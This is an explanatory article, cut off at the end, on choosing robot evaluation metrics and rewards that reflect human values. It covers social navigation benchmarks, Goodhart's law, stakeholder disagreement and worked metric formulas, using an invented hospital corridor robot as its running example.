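# Aligning robot evaluation metrics with human values

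## What robot scores measure and why they can mislead

Robot evaluation measures how well a robot does its work, usually with a few numbers such as how often it reached its destination, how long the journey took and how close it came to people on the way. Engineers use these numbers to compare designs, to choose a version for a real building and often to train the robot. Each number is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for the target, which is what people want from the robot. A hospital, for instance, wants medicines to arrive on time and nobody in the corridors to feel pushed aside. A distance sensor can't measure that feeling, so engineers record how close the robot comes to people, along with its travel times. Aligning a metric with human values means choosing or building it so that the score rises when the robot serves people better and falls when it serves them worse.

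### Controllers, trials and benchmarks

A robot's controller is the program that decides how it moves. At each moment, the controller takes in information such as the robot's speed and the positions of nearby people, and outputs a command, such as a velocity. Papers on robot learning usually call the controller a policy. Two robots with identical bodies can behave quite differently if they run different controllers.

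A trial, or episode, is one attempt at a task. In navigation, it typically ends when the robot arrives, hits something or runs out of time. The outcome of a single trial depends a good deal on luck, such as where people happened to walk, so researchers run many trials and report averages.

A benchmark fixes the trials and the scoring so that different teams can compare results. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a set of scenarios, a set of metrics and a procedure for collecting those metrics. A scenario specifies the surroundings, the robot's task and what the people do. In the "frontal approach" scenario, a robot and a person head toward each other in a space wide enough for both to pass, and the robot fails if it hits the person or does not get out within the time limit. A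 benchmark that anyone can enter, with success criteria and a ranked leaderboard, is called a challenge.

The benchmark in *SONG* (2026), a photorealistic simulation platform, scores robots on effectiveness, safety and social compliance. Effectiveness covers the success rate, the efficiency of the route in length and time, the average completion time and the share of trials that time out. Safety covers separate counts of collisions with obstacles and with pedestrians. Social compliance covers the share of steps in which the robot stays at least half a metre from the nearest person, its closest approach to a person, and the smoothness of its path. A program can compute all of these measures from a log of the trial. The pedestrians are animated figures, so the scores include no human reports of how the robot's behaviour felt.

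### Robots that move among people

People expect a social robot to recognise social cues and norms and respond to them appropriately. Francis and colleagues point out that a voice or an expressive face does not make a robot social, because a robot can have both and still be unpleasant to deal with. They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own navigation goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it is no worse than before, and perhaps better. They break this definition into eight principles, including safety and comfort. A log of positions is not enough to show whether a robot meets the definition, because it does not record the experience of those around the robot.

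Navigation metrics have slowly expanded to include a robot's effect on people. Early researchers measured whether the robot completed its task, reporting success rates or kilometres driven without incident. Later researchers added quality metrics, which measure how well the robot did the task. The best known is success weighted by path length, which gives full credit only if the robot arrives by the shortest route. More recent work has added social metrics, such as how much of the time the robot stays out of people's personal space, or how people answer a questionnaire. Researchers largely agree on a few measures for traditional navigation, but recent surveys have found close to a hundred in use for social navigation.

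Francis and colleagues consider surveying people arguably the best way to find out whether a robot navigates well, but surveys are slow and expensive, and small studies give results that others may fail to reproduce. Hand-crafted metrics, which a formula computes from recorded motion, are cheap and repeatable, and researchers use them as proxies for surveys. A distance score is therefore two steps removed from the experience researchers want to measure, because it stands in for a survey answer, which is itself one person's report of that experience.

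### An invented example

In an invented case, a hospital delivery robot has to carry a box of medicines down a corridor 10 m long and 2.4 m wide. One pedestrian walks toward it from the far end, keeping to one side. The robot can travel at 1 m per second, and the trial ends after 30 seconds if it has not arrived. Controller A drives straight down the middle at full speed and passes close to the pedestrian. Controller B slows, moves to the free side, lets the pedestrian pass and returns to the middle. Controller C pulls over to the wall at its starting point and waits until the trial times out.

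| Controller | Reaches the goal | Time | Distance travelled | Smallest gap to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (drives straight) | yes | 10 s | 10.0 m | 0.3 m |
| B (gives way) | yes | 14 s | 10.6 m | 1.1 m |
| C (waits) | no | 30 s, the limit | 0.9 m | 1.2 m |

None of the three hits anyone. A has the best time and the shortest completed route, C keeps the largest gap, and B is not the sole leader in any column. The pedestrian might still like B best, while a nurse waiting for the box might prefer A.

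### From metric to reward

A metric judges a robot's behaviour, while a reward trains it. In reinforcement learning, a method by which a controller improves through trial and error, the training software issues a number after each step and the learning algorithm adjusts the controller to collect a larger total. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out how the two relate. Write τ for the record of one trial, a sequence of situations s and actions a. The reward function R assigns a number to every step, and the sum is the return:

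G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … , and so on to the last step.

The score of a controller π is its expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], where G(τ) is the return from a single trial τ. A performance metric has the same form, assigning a number to each trial and ranking controllers by their averages. Changing the definition of G usually changes both the ranking and the controller that training produces.

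Suppose the robot in the corridor earns one point for each metre of progress toward the goal and ten for arriving, and loses ten for a collision. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) uses these settings for its simplest comparison case. Controllers A and B each collect about 20 points, because B's detour still leaves it 10 m nearer the goal. C collects roughly nothing. Learning algorithms commonly count later rewards for slightly less, which favours A because it arrives four seconds sooner. The reward takes no account of the pedestrian unless there is a collision.

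An obvious remedy is to put a social metric into the reward, and researchers have good reasons to do so. Training needs a score that a computer can produce without human help. Soualhi and colleagues train each controller for ten million time steps, which is far too many for a panel of people to rate. It also makes little sense to train a robot for one thing and test it for another. Knox and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the return from the true reward be equivalent to the main evaluation metric. Sometimes the reward and the metric already take the same form. The training experiments in *RoboReward* (2026), a study of models that score robot behaviour, use one reward for a whole episode, as is now standard in many applications of reinforcement learning to robots.

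Published reward formulas contain much the same items that benchmarks report. For example, the reward in *SINRL* (2025), a study of socially integrated navigation, includes a bonus for reaching the goal and penalties for colliding, running out of time and entering someone's personal space.

Turning even a sound metric into a reward takes care. Francis and colleagues warn that a metric that scores single moments is a suitable reward only if the sum of its scores over time reflects performance on the whole task, which it generally does not. Designers also add hints about how to behave to the reward. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 of them included such hints, for example rewarding the car for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage the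 car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves erratically at the kerb, even if moving over is the safest course.

Soualhi and colleagues converted personal space into a reward for training robots and measures for testing them. The reward surrounds each simulated person with a penalty field that is strongest near the body and fades with distance, following the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory of interpersonal distance. The robot loses points when a step increases its overlap with the field and gains points when a step reduces it. The researchers then tested the trained controllers on measures including closest approach and the share of time spent within 0.45 m of a person. In a simulated corridor with 15 people, one of their two navigation methods increased its average closest approach from 0.16 m to 0.67 m and cut its time within 0.45 m of a person from 10.9% to 5.5%. Its success rate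 rose from 72% to 74%, and its trips took about 8% longer. This is a clear gain on these measures, but training and testing both rely on the same theory of distance, and the researchers leave a study of human preferences to future work.

### Goodhart's law

The worry about pursuing a measure in this way is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to guide policy by the quantity of money. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to pick the count that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns were worst for the counts that the banks had picked. Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, commented on this at a conference in Sydney that year. His law is that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once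 pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities. She uses "target" to mean the number people try to improve, whereas in robot evaluation it means what the number is supposed to represent. Her claim is also more sweeping than Goodhart's. He described a tendency, which is all his evidence could support.

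*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) collects later cases. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, or left patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they were.

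Hospital managers had a motive to bend the figures, but a robot's score can be distorted without one. Training a neural network means adjusting it to improve some measure, so the measure is by definition the goal, as Thomas and Uminsky observe. The effect doesn't depend on learning, because a team that writes fifty controllers by hand and keeps the top scorer is also optimising for its metric, though usually less strongly than a long training run does.

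### Agreement now and agreement later

Two questions about a metric are easy to confuse: whether it matches people's current judgments of robots they have already seen, and whether it will still match their judgments after designers have selected or trained robots to score well on it.

*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared numerical metrics with people's assessments and concluded that the metrics capture some aspects of a robot's behaviour but represent important subjective factors poorly. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (Wenzel and Probst, 2025) shows one way this can happen, in a simulation much like the corridor. Two agents approached each other from 20 m apart, each programmed either to give way early or to continue straight. When the robot continued straight and the other agent stepped aside, the robot intruded on personal space at a rate of 0.11, with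 an average clearance of 1.18 m. When both gave way, the rate was 0.10 and the clearance 1.54 m. Neither clearance would have marked the robot's behaviour as critical. Wenzel and Probst then swapped the roles, so that the robot gave way and the other agent did not. Every distance measure was the same as when the robot continued straight, because the gap between two bodies is the same whichever of them made it. The robot that continued straight even scored better on smoothness. The other agent was a program and nobody rated the robots, so the experiment shows that the usual measures barely separate the two behaviours, but not how people would judge them.

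A metric that agrees with human ratings today can still disagree with them later. In the corridor example, the smallest gap ranks controller B above controller A, as the pedestrian does, so a study of only those two robots would find that the metric fully agrees with its rater. If a designer then searches many controllers for the one that scores highest on this metric, the search finds C, which delivers nothing. The formula is unchanged, but it is now applied to a robot that the study did not include.

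Adding a bonus for arrival deals with C itself, but the metric can still push robots toward similar behavior. Soualhi and colleagues kept such a bonus throughout, and when they raised the weight on personal space far enough, the robots kept larger distances and reached their goals less often, passing up gaps that were narrow but usable. They also compute their social metrics over successful trials only, because failed trials tend to end early and distort the averages. That is reasonable, but it means a robot like C would not affect the social scores and would appear only among the timeouts. To find out whether a metric still matches people's judgments once robots are optimized for it, researchers have to train or select robots on it and then ask people about the resulting robots.

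## Deciding what a good score should mean, and for whom

Checking a metric against people's judgments requires first deciding which judgments count, and whose. In the hospital corridor, controller A drove straight and controller B gave way. Which is better depends on whether the robot is there to deliver quickly, to leave people in peace, or to do some of both. Someone at the hospital has to decide that, because more measurement won't settle it.

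*Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, an undated guest post on the blog of the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends that a team first choose the human outcome it wants, rather than treat whatever the robot already logs, such as its distance from people, as the goal. The post says the people affected should have the most say at this stage. The team then looks for a proxy it can collect data on, judges its own work by that proxy and perhaps writes it into the software. It keeps re-examining both the outcome and the proxy afterwards.

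The post's main case is Facebook, which in 2017 set out to improve users' well-being and used "meaningful" interactions between people as a proxy. The company surveyed a panel of thousands of users about what they found meaningful and trained a model to predict their answers. Users supplied the data but had no part in choosing the outcome or the proxy, and Facebook published no evaluation of whether anyone's well-being improved. A robot team could make the same mistake by carefully surveying pedestrians about comfort in a hospital where people's main complaint is that medicine arrives late.

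Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 papers and found that definitions of the term were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They define alignment as an ongoing process that must balance the conflicting demands of different groups.

### Eight principles and their weights

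Francis and colleagues list possible evaluation targets for robots that move among people. The list came from discussions among researchers at a 2022 symposium, so it reflects what specialists think people want.

| Principle | What it asks of the robot | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings | Not running over a toe or damaging a wall covering |
| Comfort | Do not cause annoyance or stress | Keeping a distance, not cutting people off |
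| Legibility | Move so that others can tell where it is going | Calling "corner" before a blind turn, as restaurant staff do |
| Politeness | Be considerate in movement and in signals | Saying "excuse me" when a narrow hallway forces it close to someone |
| Social competency | Follow local conventions | Keeping to the side of the hallway that people there keep to |
| Understanding others | Predict what people are doing and make room for it | Noticing that two people are talking before passing between them |
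| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent a deadlock | Offering a person the lift first |
| Fit to context | Behave as the situation requires | Driving more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office with the same layout |

The principles overlap. A robot that makes its direction obvious is probably also safer and more pleasant to meet. Instruments can measure some principles better than others. They can record collisions, for example, but judging politeness often takes a person.

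Fit to context works differently from the other seven. Francis and colleagues treat those seven as things for the robot to optimise alongside its task, and context as what sets their relative weights. One simple way to write this down is

S(π, c) = w₀(c)·T(π) + w₁(c)·P₁(π) + … + w₇(c)·P₇(π),

where T(π) is how well controller π does its task, P₁ to P₇ are its marks on the seven principles, and every weight w depends on the context c.

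In their example, a robot crash cart bringing a doctor an emergency drug should put delivery ahead of politeness, whereas a robot delivering mail in the same hospital should give politeness more weight against speed. Invented scores show how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose controller A scores 10 for speed and 3 for politeness, and controller B scores 7 and 9. With equal weights, which might suit the mail robot, B wins by 8 to 6.5. With 90% of the weight on speed, which might suit the crash cart, A wins by 9.3 to 7.2. A ranks first whenever speed carries more than two-thirds of the weight, even though neither controller's driving has changed.

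With a weighted sum, a robot can make up for a collision by being fast enough. Francis and colleagues call avoiding harm a minimal requirement, so it makes more sense to treat safety as a limit that every controller must meet and to weight only the other measures. Courtesy can then count for less when the robot is a crash cart, but the safety limit still applies.

### Four meanings of "what people want"

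Even with the weights fixed, "what people want" can mean four things. Comfort in the moment is how someone feels while the robot is near. A stated preference is what they say they want when asked. A considered judgement is what they would say after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Actual benefit is whether the robot makes their life go better, whatever they feel or say about it.

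When a robot passes a stranger in a corridor, the encounter lasts a few seconds, so the person's mood, requests, informed preferences and actual benefit rarely differ much. They can differ more in a home. Suppose a companion robot reminds a man recovering from a hip operation to walk every afternoon. The reminders irritate him, so he tells it to stop and bring him tea instead. A week later, after his physiotherapist has explained the risks of staying in his chair, he wants the reminders back, at a time he chooses. Whether they help is a separate question, which depends on how well he walks in six months. A designer who scores the robot by his mood or his requests will prefer the version that brings tea, while one who asks him after the physiotherapist's visit will prefer the reminders and could still be wrong if the exercise doesn't suit his hip.

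*Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a humanoid that appears to care about someone may encourage uncritical attachment, while distant manufacturers or service providers control its objectives. The man might enjoy the robot's company, ask for more of it, defend it on reflection, and still see less of his friends. The paper offers no trial data on this, but its argument is reason enough not to read high ratings of a companion robot as proof of benefit. It recommends that designers aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the robot's demonstrated performance, so a trust score on which higher is always better has the wrong target.

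Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot can avoid every hazard and still make people feel unsafe, for instance because they can't predict how it will respond to a command. They also note that people leave many of their expectations unstated. Someone who tells a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but wouldn't think to say so.

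If designers aim at benefit, somebody has to define it, and the further designers move from what people say, the more they decide on other people's behalf. The guest post that Partnership on AI published warns of this paternalism. It favours a well-tested survey question about satisfaction with life as a whole, because passing moods affect the answers little, but one delivery robot would hardly change the answers to such a broad question. A sensible compromise is to match the meaning of a good score to how long the robot's effects last. Comfort is a reasonable target for a robot that people pass in a corridor. For a care robot, the target should be benefit, with the person's own considered judgement as a check on the designer's idea of it.

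### What is wrong with pursuing a proxy

Whichever meaning a team picks, it will probably end up measuring a proxy, and philosophers have tried to explain what goes wrong when people pursue one. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) examines the effect on people who adopt the measure. Nguyen defines value capture as a process in which someone has rich or still-forming values, their surroundings offer a simplified and often numerical version, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without any adjustment. He describes a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because their fitness trackers showed too few steps.

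People can use a proxy without capture if they regularly ask whether it still serves the fuller value, and change or drop it if it doesn't. Capture can also be hard to notice, because people may describe their values as they always did while deciding every practical case by a number. Nguyen calls this application capture. Members of a robotics team, for example, may sincerely want patients to feel at ease and still approve each new version because the robot's minimum distance from patients increased by five centimetres.

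Nguyen's main objection is that captured values fit people badly. People do better with values they have adjusted to their own circumstances through experience. Institutions need numbers that are easy to collect and compare across many sites, so their metrics are not tailored to anyone's particular circumstances. He argues that the fit is no better when people choose such metrics freely, as they often do to help them exercise or learn a language. He does not think capture is always wrong, since it saves effort. Benchmark designers face the same trade-off. A single half-metre threshold lets laboratories compare results, but a children's ward and a warehouse may need different distances.

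In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but thinks it is not yet clear what. Every proxy leaves something out, but proxies are useful, so he asks when maximising one makes things worse. He answers with a model in which resources are limited and the proxy covers only some of the features that matter. In this model, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, because any resources used on those features could have gone to the proxy instead.

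In his example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. The true value of a situation is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible situation has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. That lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4, for someone who starts with 2 of each.

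Whether the proxy does harm thus depends on the starting point. Neth's condition for harm, Actual Balance, holds when some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every feasible situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. A hospital whose porters already deliver medicines would meet this condition if it replaced them with controller C, which scores highest on distance from people. Neth's results concern the long run, and he allows that a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard. He suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires a way to tell when that happens.

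Neth presents his argument as support for Nguyen, and the two mostly agree, but they differ on when a proxy does harm, which matters for robot teams. In Neth's model, a proxy does no harm as long as true value has not fallen. On Nguyen's account, a team may already have lost something while its results are still good, because it has stopped adjusting its aims to the place where the robot works.

### Which failures people can accept

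If every proxy falls short, a team needs to know how large a shortfall is tolerable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that fully aligning autonomous robots with human values is impossible both in theory and in practice. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone. A short list of values leaves much to interpretation, and a long one may contain conflicts. Values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them with all their background assumptions and exceptions. Even a very closely aligned robot could do something people find unacceptable. The paper concludes that designers should ask which remaining failures society can accept, rather than simply maximising alignment.

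They compare this to building a playground. Some children will fall whatever the design, so the builders limit the height and soften the ground. The remaining risk is acceptable if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. Whether it is limited depends on how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people face it, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms add up. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, but a catastrophic one is not acceptable just because it is unlikely. Whether the risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get redress. Majority approval is not enough, because people may put up with a technology for lack of information or alternatives. Reassessment matters because conditions change. For example, children have burned themselves on playground equipment as temperatures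 have risen.

Van Lier and colleagues' proposal is meant for robots that keep learning after deployment. A delivery robot with a fixed controller should bring fewer surprises, but the disputes over whose values to use apply to it just as much. The proposal doesn't resolve those disputes, because it leaves a group of experts and stakeholders to judge what is acceptable, and somebody has to choose the group. It also sets no numerical threshold. It does give robot evaluators a reason to report failures separately, by severity and by who suffers them, since a single average hides both.

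### When people disagree about the robot

Suppose the hospital asks three people to rate both controllers from 1 to 10 after a week of deliveries. Two of them, a nurse and a bedridden patient, are waiting for medicines. The third, a wheelchair user, meets the robot in the corridor and can't easily move aside when it comes straight at her. The ratings are invented.

| | A (drives straight) | B (gives way) |
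|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 9 | 6 |
| Patient | 8 | 6 |
| Wheelchair user | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 5 |

The hospital will choose A if it goes by the average and B if it goes by the worst-off person.

The case for the average is that it counts everyone equally, so a large gain for many people can outweigh a small loss for one. A single odd rating also matters less as the number of raters grows. But the result depends on whom the hospital asks. If two more nurses give the same ratings as the first, A's lead grows from 0.7 to 1.6 points, although nothing has changed for the wheelchair user.

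Going by the worst-off person's score protects people like her, who did not ask for the robot and may have no other route. Van Lier and colleagues object to systems that place the entire burden on a few vulnerable people, though they do not endorse this rule by name. However, the rule lets one person decide the outcome, even if they misread the scale or dislike all robots. It also ignores how much everyone else loses, so it would still favour B if B were so slow that the nurse and the patient each gave it a 3.

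Both rules require ratings from different people to be comparable. Averaging requires one point to be worth the same to everyone, and the worst-off rule requires one person's 2 to be worse than another's 5. Neth's model assumes that someone has already made the ratings comparable.

A hospital could combine the rules by requiring an average of at least 4 from every group of people who deal with the robot, then picking the controller with the best overall average among those that pass. B would win because A fails with wheelchair users, and averaging within groups limits the influence of one stray rating. Someone still has to choose the groups and the minimum. The hospital also has to keep raters who disagree with the majority, since dropping them would remove the wheelchair user's 2. Sometimes a better controller makes the choice unnecessary. Francis and colleagues count differences in people's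 abilities as part of context, and a robot that gives way to wheelchair users but keeps its pace when the corridor is clear might satisfy all three raters.

### Asking the public which tasks matter

People can also disagree about which jobs a robot should do. Researchers have usually picked benchmark tasks themselves, but for *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked the public. They gathered everyday activities from time-use surveys and the how-to website WikiHow, and kept 2,090 after filtering. They then recruited 1,461 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs, in a survey aimed at the general US population. Respondents rated activities in batches of 50, from 1 to 10, for how much they wanted a robot to do each one. Every activity received 50 ratings, and the researchers used repeated questions to help them reject careless answers.

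Average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreational activities such as playing games scored lowest. The benchmark consists of the 909 top-rated activities and 91 from an earlier version.

The survey is better evidence than researchers' guesses, but Li and colleagues limited the choices before anyone answered. They removed activities that their simulator could not reproduce and any that involved other people or live animals, so respondents could not ask for help with feeding a parent or for company. Opinions on such social tasks vary. In *Public Acceptance of Cybernetic Avatars in the service sector* (2025), a survey of 1,001 Dubai residents, 72.5% agreed that robot avatars could give information to customers, but only 50.2% agreed that they could provide companionship and entertainment.

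When researchers filter requests after a survey, readers can at least see how much of what people asked for was left out. Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, asked 129 people to write their own requests for a robot in a home with internet-connected appliances, and kept 1,443 requests from 108 of them. Of the 871 requests that combined operating an appliance with a step only a robot's body could do, they dropped 327 because the simulator could not run them. The final benchmark has 40 tasks.

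Survey results also depend on who is asked. Only 5.74% of BEHAVIOR-1K survey respondents reported a disability, and Li and colleagues suggest surveying disabled and elderly people separately. Asking other people what disabled people need may be a poor substitute for asking them directly. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), disabled participants wanted help with eating, drinking and scratching. Relatives and medical professionals mentioned eating too, but also listed making the bed, laundry and documentation. The groups were small, and the relatives and professionals answered before they knew about the arm, so the difference is only suggestive.

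A rating from 1 to 10 also doesn't show why someone wants a task automated. BEHAVIOR-1K asked people how much they wanted a robot to do something, but the scale ran from "less beneficial" to "most beneficial", which mixes preference with benefit. In *Why Automate This?*, Ray, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings, which they attribute to 1,949 participants, with national data on how Americans spend their time and how they feel while doing so. The time an activity takes had almost no relation to the wish to automate it (rank correlation 0.03). The wish was stronger for activities that people were less happy doing (−0.36) and for those that caused more pain (0.30). These are modest correlations between averages from different groups of people. Men ranked laundry and sewing much higher for automation than women did, although men spend far less time on them. A household's rating can therefore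 depend on whether the person answering does the laundry.

A ranked list of tasks also doesn't specify how to do them. Many people want a robot to wash the floor, but they may disagree about whether it should do so while a baby sleeps next door. *RobotValues* (2026) addresses such decisions with a benchmark of household situations in which human values conflict, and it labels the values involved in each action.

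## Choosing measures a computer can calculate

Once a team has decided what it wants from a robot, it needs a way to measure it. The easiest measures to obtain are those a program can calculate from the log of a trial, which records the positions and speeds of the robot and the people around it at each moment. Francis and colleagues recommend 19 hand-crafted metrics, most of which need little more than this log. The table lists six of them, plus cumulative heading change and social work, which are also common in social navigation research.

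In the formulas, S is 1 if the robot reached its goal and 0 if it did not. ℓ is the length of the shortest possible route, and p is the length of the route the robot took. d is the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and θ is the robot's heading.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | average of S over all trials | none (0 to 1) | higher |
| Success weighted by path length (SPL) | average of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ) over all trials | none (0 to 1) | higher |
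| Time to goal | arrival time − start time | seconds | lower |
| Minimum distance to a person | smallest d in the trial | metres | higher |
| Personal space compliance | time with d under 0.5 m / total time | none (0 to 1) | lower, as worded here |
| Minimum time to collision | shortest predicted time until contact, if everyone keeps their current velocity | seconds | higher |
| Cumulative heading change | sum of the sizes of all changes in θ | radians | lower |
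| Social work | sum of modelled repulsive forces on the robot, and from the robot on each person | the model's force units | lower |

### Arriving, and how quickly

Controllers A and B from the hospital corridor have the same success rate, because both deliver the box. Success rate also depends on who is in the trials. Researchers at the symposium that led to Francis and colleagues' paper described robots that had a good record of avoiding collisions around their developers but ran into visitors, probably because the developers had learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

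SPL gives less credit for a longer route. The shortest route in the corridor is 10 m, so A scores 10/10 = 1.00 and B, which travelled 10.6 m, scores 10/10.6 = 0.94. C scores 0. A scores higher than B even though it is less considerate, and giving the pedestrian more room would lower B's score further, to 0.91 for an 11 m route. The fraction is worth checking before programming this measure, because the description in Francis and colleagues' table puts the robot's own path length in the numerator, which would give every completed trip a score of 1.

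SPL does not measure time. A robot that stops on the direct route for ten seconds to let a hospital bed pass still scores 1.00. Time to goal includes the wait, and in the corridor A does better on this measure, by 10 seconds to 14. C has no arrival time, and if a team averages only completed trips, a controller that gives up in crowded corridors can look faster than one that gets through them. Time to goal also does not measure what happens at the finish. In August 2026 a robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing beat the human record for 100 metres. According to the website Understanding Robots, the robots in that event ran into a barrier instead of stopping, and one caught fire.

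### Keeping a distance

Ranking by minimum distance to a person puts C first, although C never delivers anything. The measure also depends on a single instant, so a robot that passes close to someone once gets the same value as one that follows them down the whole corridor at that distance.

Personal space compliance takes duration into account, but its name is misleading. Francis and colleagues define it as the share of the trajectory in which the nearest person is closer than a threshold, set at 0.5 m. By this definition, a robot that intrudes all the time scores close to 1, so lower is better. The SONG benchmark instead measures the share of steps in which the robot stays at least 0.5 m away. A score of 0.95 would therefore be very good in SONG but very bad under Francis and colleagues' definition. Their table also gives the unit as metres, although a share has no unit.

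Suppose the robot and the pedestrian are each 0.6 m across and the pedestrian walks at 1 m per second. Measured between their edges, A then spends about 0.63 seconds within half a metre of the pedestrian, or 6% of its ten-second trip, while B and C spend none. In a corridor twice as long, the same close pass would take up only 3% of the trip but feel no different to the pedestrian. If the program measures between centres instead, A never comes nearer than 0.9 m and gets a perfect score. Papers that report this measure need to state the threshold and the points used to measure the distance.

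To calculate minimum time to collision, the program assumes at each step that everyone will keep their current velocity, and works out how many seconds remain until they touch. The lowest value is the score for the trial, in seconds, though the table prints metres here too. The measure is defined only when the straight-line prediction ends in contact, a condition that Wenzel and Probst consider too restrictive for movement in two dimensions. In the corridor, A's straight line misses the pedestrian by 0.3 m, so the program never predicts a collision and A looks just as safe as B.

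### Smoothness and social force

Cumulative heading change is a proxy for smooth, natural-looking movement, because a robot that keeps twitching left and right builds up a high total. A never turns, so it scores 0. B veers to the side, straightens, veers back and straightens again. For its route to be 10.6 m long, each of these four turns must be about 41°, for a total of 2.9 radians. B therefore scores worse than A because of the manoeuvre that gave the pedestrian more room.

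The social work metric comes from the social force model, which describes people in a crowd as if forces moved them. One force pulls each person toward their destination, and others push them away from people and walls. Social work is usually calculated by adding up, over every time step of a trial, the modeled repulsion on the robot and the repulsion the robot exerts on each person. Despite the name, it doesn't multiply force by distance. Unlike minimum distance, it accounts for everyone near the robot and how long they stay there.

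The forces are assumptions, though, and changing how fast the repulsion fades with distance will change the scores. Totals also grow with the length of the trial, so B's extra four seconds can count against it. Several of the simulators Francis and colleagues review use the social force model to move their pedestrians. If the same model moves the pedestrians and scores the robot, a good score is weak evidence about real people.

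None of these formulas includes sound or light, so a robot that calls out before a blind corner gets no credit for it. Francis and colleagues consider this unfair to robots that can signal.

### Measuring who gave way

In Wenzel and Probst's simulation of two agents meeting head-on, the distance measures and the minimum time to collision (3.63 seconds) were the same whichever agent stepped aside. The minimum time to collision rose to 4.79 seconds when both gave way, but engineers would normally consider both values safe. Wenzel and Probst attribute the problem to human adaptability. People quickly learn to walk around an unresponsive robot, so even a crude controller causes few collisions, and the pedestrians' good behaviour improves the robot's score.

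They propose two metrics to fill this gap. Both start from the predicted distance at closest encounter, which is how near the two centres would come if neither agent changed speed or direction:

pDCE = |r × v| / |v|,

where r is the position of one agent relative to the other and v is their relative velocity. The conflict potential at that moment is

CP = max(0, 1 − pDCE / (s₁ + s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the radii of circles drawn around the two agents. CP is 1 when they are heading straight for each other and 0 when the circles would miss. Conflict intensity is the total of CP over the encounter, I = ∫ CP dt, so a robot that moves aside early gets a lower score than one that swerves at the last moment, even if the final gap is the same.

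Responsibility measures how much of the conflict each agent removed. At each step the program compares the actual CP with what it would have been if the agent had kept its previous velocity. It adds up the agent's reductions and divides the total by the CP at the start.

| Who gives way | Conflict intensity | Robot's responsibility | Other agent's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.26 | 0 | 0 |
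| Only the other agent | 4.91 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the robot | 4.91 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 3.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Responsibility clearly separates the two middle rows.

The same calculation works for the hospital corridor, with a circle of 0.3 m for the robot and 1.2 m of personal space around the pedestrian. A's line passes 0.9 m from the pedestrian's centre, so CP is 1 − 0.9/1.5 = 0.4. CP stays at 0.4 for the five seconds until they pass, which gives an intensity of 2.0. A and the pedestrian both have a responsibility of 0. The pedestrian moved to the wall before the encounter began, so that move doesn't count. B moves over far enough to reduce CP to 0, so its responsibility is 1. C's responsibility is also 1, because pulling over to the wall resolves the conflict completely.

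If the circles are only as large as the two bodies, no conflict exists at the start, so the formula divides by zero and responsibility is undefined.

Wenzel and Probst tested the metrics on pairs of programmed agents, and they suggest averaging over encounters when a robot meets a crowd. They did not ask people whether a robot with higher responsibility was more pleasant to meet. The best value also isn't obvious, because a responsibility of 1 means the robot did all the yielding, which may suit a mail robot but not a crash cart.

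### What pass or fail leaves out

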